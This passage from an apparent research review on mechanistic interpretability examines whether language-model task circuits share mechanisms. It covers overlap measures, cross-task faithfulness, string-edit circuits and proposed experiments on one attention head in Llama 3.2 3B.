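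This is a good reason not to dismiss the shared core, but the ablations don't show whether the core does anything like this. The gap would be equally small whether the shared components performed the same operation on every task, performed a different one on each, or supplied information about token identity that other components used. Li and Subramani criticise earlier work, including the comparison of IOI with Colored Objects, for not separating a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The criticism is partly fair, since two control tasks aren't many. But Merullo and colleagues also compared what the heads do and tested how they affect each other, and the specificity gap measures neither.

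### Running one task's circuit on another

Researchers can also test whether the circuit for task A is enough to perform task B. They calculate the circuit's faithfulness on B, called *cross-task faithfulness*. A value of 0.1 means that A's circuit recovers a tenth of the model's performance on B.

Hanna and colleagues measured this for five tasks on the form of language and five on its use. The median was 0.11 between different form tasks and 0.14 between different use tasks. Between form and use tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

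Every circuit in this study includes all the model's MLP blocks, yet a typical circuit recovers little of the performance on another task. Components can therefore be in every circuit without being able to do much by themselves. General infrastructure should behave this way, since many tasks fail without it but it isn't enough for any of them. However, two circuits may connect the blocks through different edges, so the experiment doesn't test a fixed backbone in isolation.

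The tasks also grouped more clearly by cross-task faithfulness than by overlap. When Hanna and colleagues clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five form tasks grouped together. The split was sharper for circuits made of whole components or single dimensions of their outputs. Among the whole-component circuits, those for verb agreement and for choosing between "never" and "ever" did relatively well on each other's tasks, on made-up plurals and on gendered pronouns.

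The form tasks may share some operations, such as tracking grammatical number, even though their circuits overlap little. Alternatively, some form tasks may need so little of the model that any circuit can do them, but then the circuits for use tasks should do them well too, and mostly they don't.

The circuits for IOI, Colored Objects and the task of remembering which object is in which box overlap more than most pairs, with an average index of 0.27. But the three tasks don't form a clear group by cross-task faithfulness. Either the mechanism found in GPT-2 Medium is less important in these larger models, or the tasks share some steps but not enough for one task's circuit to perform another task.

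The second possibility is a general limitation of the test. Suppose two tasks each need three steps in sequence and share the first two. The circuit for task A lacks the third step of task B, so it may fail completely on task B despite containing both shared steps. Low cross-task faithfulness therefore doesn't rule out a shared step, although high cross-task faithfulness is good evidence that a circuit contains what the other task needs.

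### String edits that overlap but don't transfer

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) ran both kinds of comparison on tasks whose relationships are known in advance. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to perform operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, or moving the first symbol to the end. For each operation, they trained a mask to find a small set of individual activations that would reproduce the model's output when every other activation was fixed at its average.

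Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, and about 60% of the smaller circuit in each pair was also in the larger one. But these circuits did worse on each other's tasks than many circuits with less overlap, even though all three operations rearrange the string and could plausibly share a mechanism.

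Transfer in the other cases was often one-way. The circuit for repeating a string twice got 90% of copying problems right, but the copy circuit couldn't repeat a string. The copy circuit is the smallest and lies largely inside the others, which fits the idea that longer operations include copying as a step.

Part of the apparent transfer between tasks comes from the scoring method. To swap the ends of A B C D E, the model has to write E B C D A. Copying the original string gets the middle three symbols right, or 60% of the answer. Mondorf and colleagues scored the copy circuit on the swapping task by how closely its predictions matched the full model's, with 1 being a perfect match. It scored 0.64 over the whole string but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers. Tests of transfer should therefore measure performance at the positions where the tasks' answers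 differ.

The low scores may also be partly due to how the circuit was tested. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copy circuit on a swapping problem, they fixed all the other activations at their averages from copying problems. Every copying problem contains the instruction to copy, and averaging preserves anything constant, so the circuit may have kept copying partly because the averages still contained that instruction. Running it with averages from a mixture of tasks would show how much this matters.

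Combining circuits gave more direct evidence of reusable parts. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform "echo", which copies a string and then writes its last symbol again. A circuit with all the components of both got 78% of echo problems right. However, the combined circuit sometimes did worse on the original tasks. The model was also small and trained only on string edits, so it may be more modular than a general language model.

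### Sharing an answer format

Two tasks can share a mechanism that has little to do with what makes either of them interesting. For example, one task might ask whether a number is prime and another whether a sentence is grammatical, both answered "yes" or "no". In both tasks, the model has to turn its judgement into one of those two words. If the same components do this last step, swapping those components' outputs between prompts could flip the answer on both tasks, even if the model makes the two judgements in different ways.

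Li and Subramani's results show signs of a shared task mechanism. With RelP, circuits for different tasks overlap by about 0.38 on average, but those for the coloured-objects question and the science questions overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, depending on the model. Looking up a colour in a passage and answering a science question require different information, but both tasks use lettered options. Because the corrupted prompts only reorder the options, the method is also more likely to select components that connect the right option to its letter.

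Such components count as a shared task mechanism, because multiple-choice tasks need them and addition doesn't. The multiple-choice tasks share a way of reporting an answer. To test whether two of them share anything more, researchers can keep each question but change how the model has to answer, for example by asking for the colour itself instead of a letter. Components that then disappear from both circuits probably handle the answer format.

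Errors can also help distinguish general infrastructure from a shared task mechanism. In GPT-2 Medium, one mover head attends too strongly to the word "brown" and causes many of the wrong answers on Colored Objects when "brown" is an option. The head's activity on a prompt therefore helps explain which wrong answer the model gives, whereas a component that only supported the answer format would affect right and wrong options alike.

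### Testing one head

L15H18 in Llama 3.2 3B would be a good component to test. It is one of the three heads that appear in all six task circuits. It gives a large share of its attention to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI, above the 97th percentile for the model's heads in each case. It could be general infrastructure for giving answers or perform an operation that these six tasks happen to share. Four experiments would help decide between these possibilities.

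The first step is to add control tasks unlike the six existing ones, which all end with a short answer that depends on particular tokens in the prompt. One control could be predicting the next word in the middle of ordinary prose, and another could be completing a set phrase such as "once upon a". A third could be repeating a random token, which requires the model to fetch something from the prompt but involves no sentence or question. If L15H18 scores highly only when the model has to fetch something, it isn't needed for language processing in general. The researchers should also use several kinds of corrupted prompt, in case one cancels the head's output.

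**2. Ablate the head on every task.** Li and Subramani removed whole circuits, which leaves the effect of this one head unknown. Replacing only its output with an average is less likely to reduce accuracy to its minimum on every task. The drop in the right answer's log-probability is a better measure than accuracy, since removing one head may weaken an answer without changing it. Ablating other heads in the same layer provides a baseline. A small drop wouldn't prove the head is unimportant, because other heads can take over, as they do when researchers remove the name movers from the IOI circuit.

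**3. Swap the content.** The next step is to save the head's output at the end of an IOI prompt whose answer is "Mary" and insert it into one whose answer is "John". If "Mary" becomes more likely, and the same happens with many other names, the head's states influence which answer the model gives. The researchers can then take the output from a different task with the same answer, such as this one:

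> The red box belongs to Mary and the blue box belongs to John. The red box belongs to

If this output also makes "Mary" more likely in the IOI prompt, the head is writing something that both tasks use in the same way. The order of the names should vary between prompts to separate the effect of a name from the effect of its position.

Attention weights show where L15H18 reads from, but not what it writes or which later components use its output. To compare what the head does across tasks, researchers could check which tokens' logits its output raises, then use path patching to follow that output through the model.

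The pattern across all four experiments matters more than any one result:

| Experiment | Constant support | General processing | Mechanism shared by some tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated controls | Low attribution score everywhere | High score on nearly every task | High score only where the operation is needed |
| Ablation | Zeroing may harm many tasks; averaging does little | Harms nearly every task | Harms the tasks that need the operation |
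| Swapping content | Answer stays the same | Answer may follow the new content | Answer follows, including between tasks that share the operation |
| Comparing roles | Same output whatever the content | Same processing of almost any token | Same operation on different content |

L15H18's attribution scores make the first column unlikely. Its attention pattern fits either of the other two, and addition is the task most likely to distinguish them. A head could solve IOI by copying the name it attends to, but copying a digit from the question usually gives the wrong answer to an addition problem. L15H18 must therefore either do something different on addition or pass the digits to other components that compute the sum.
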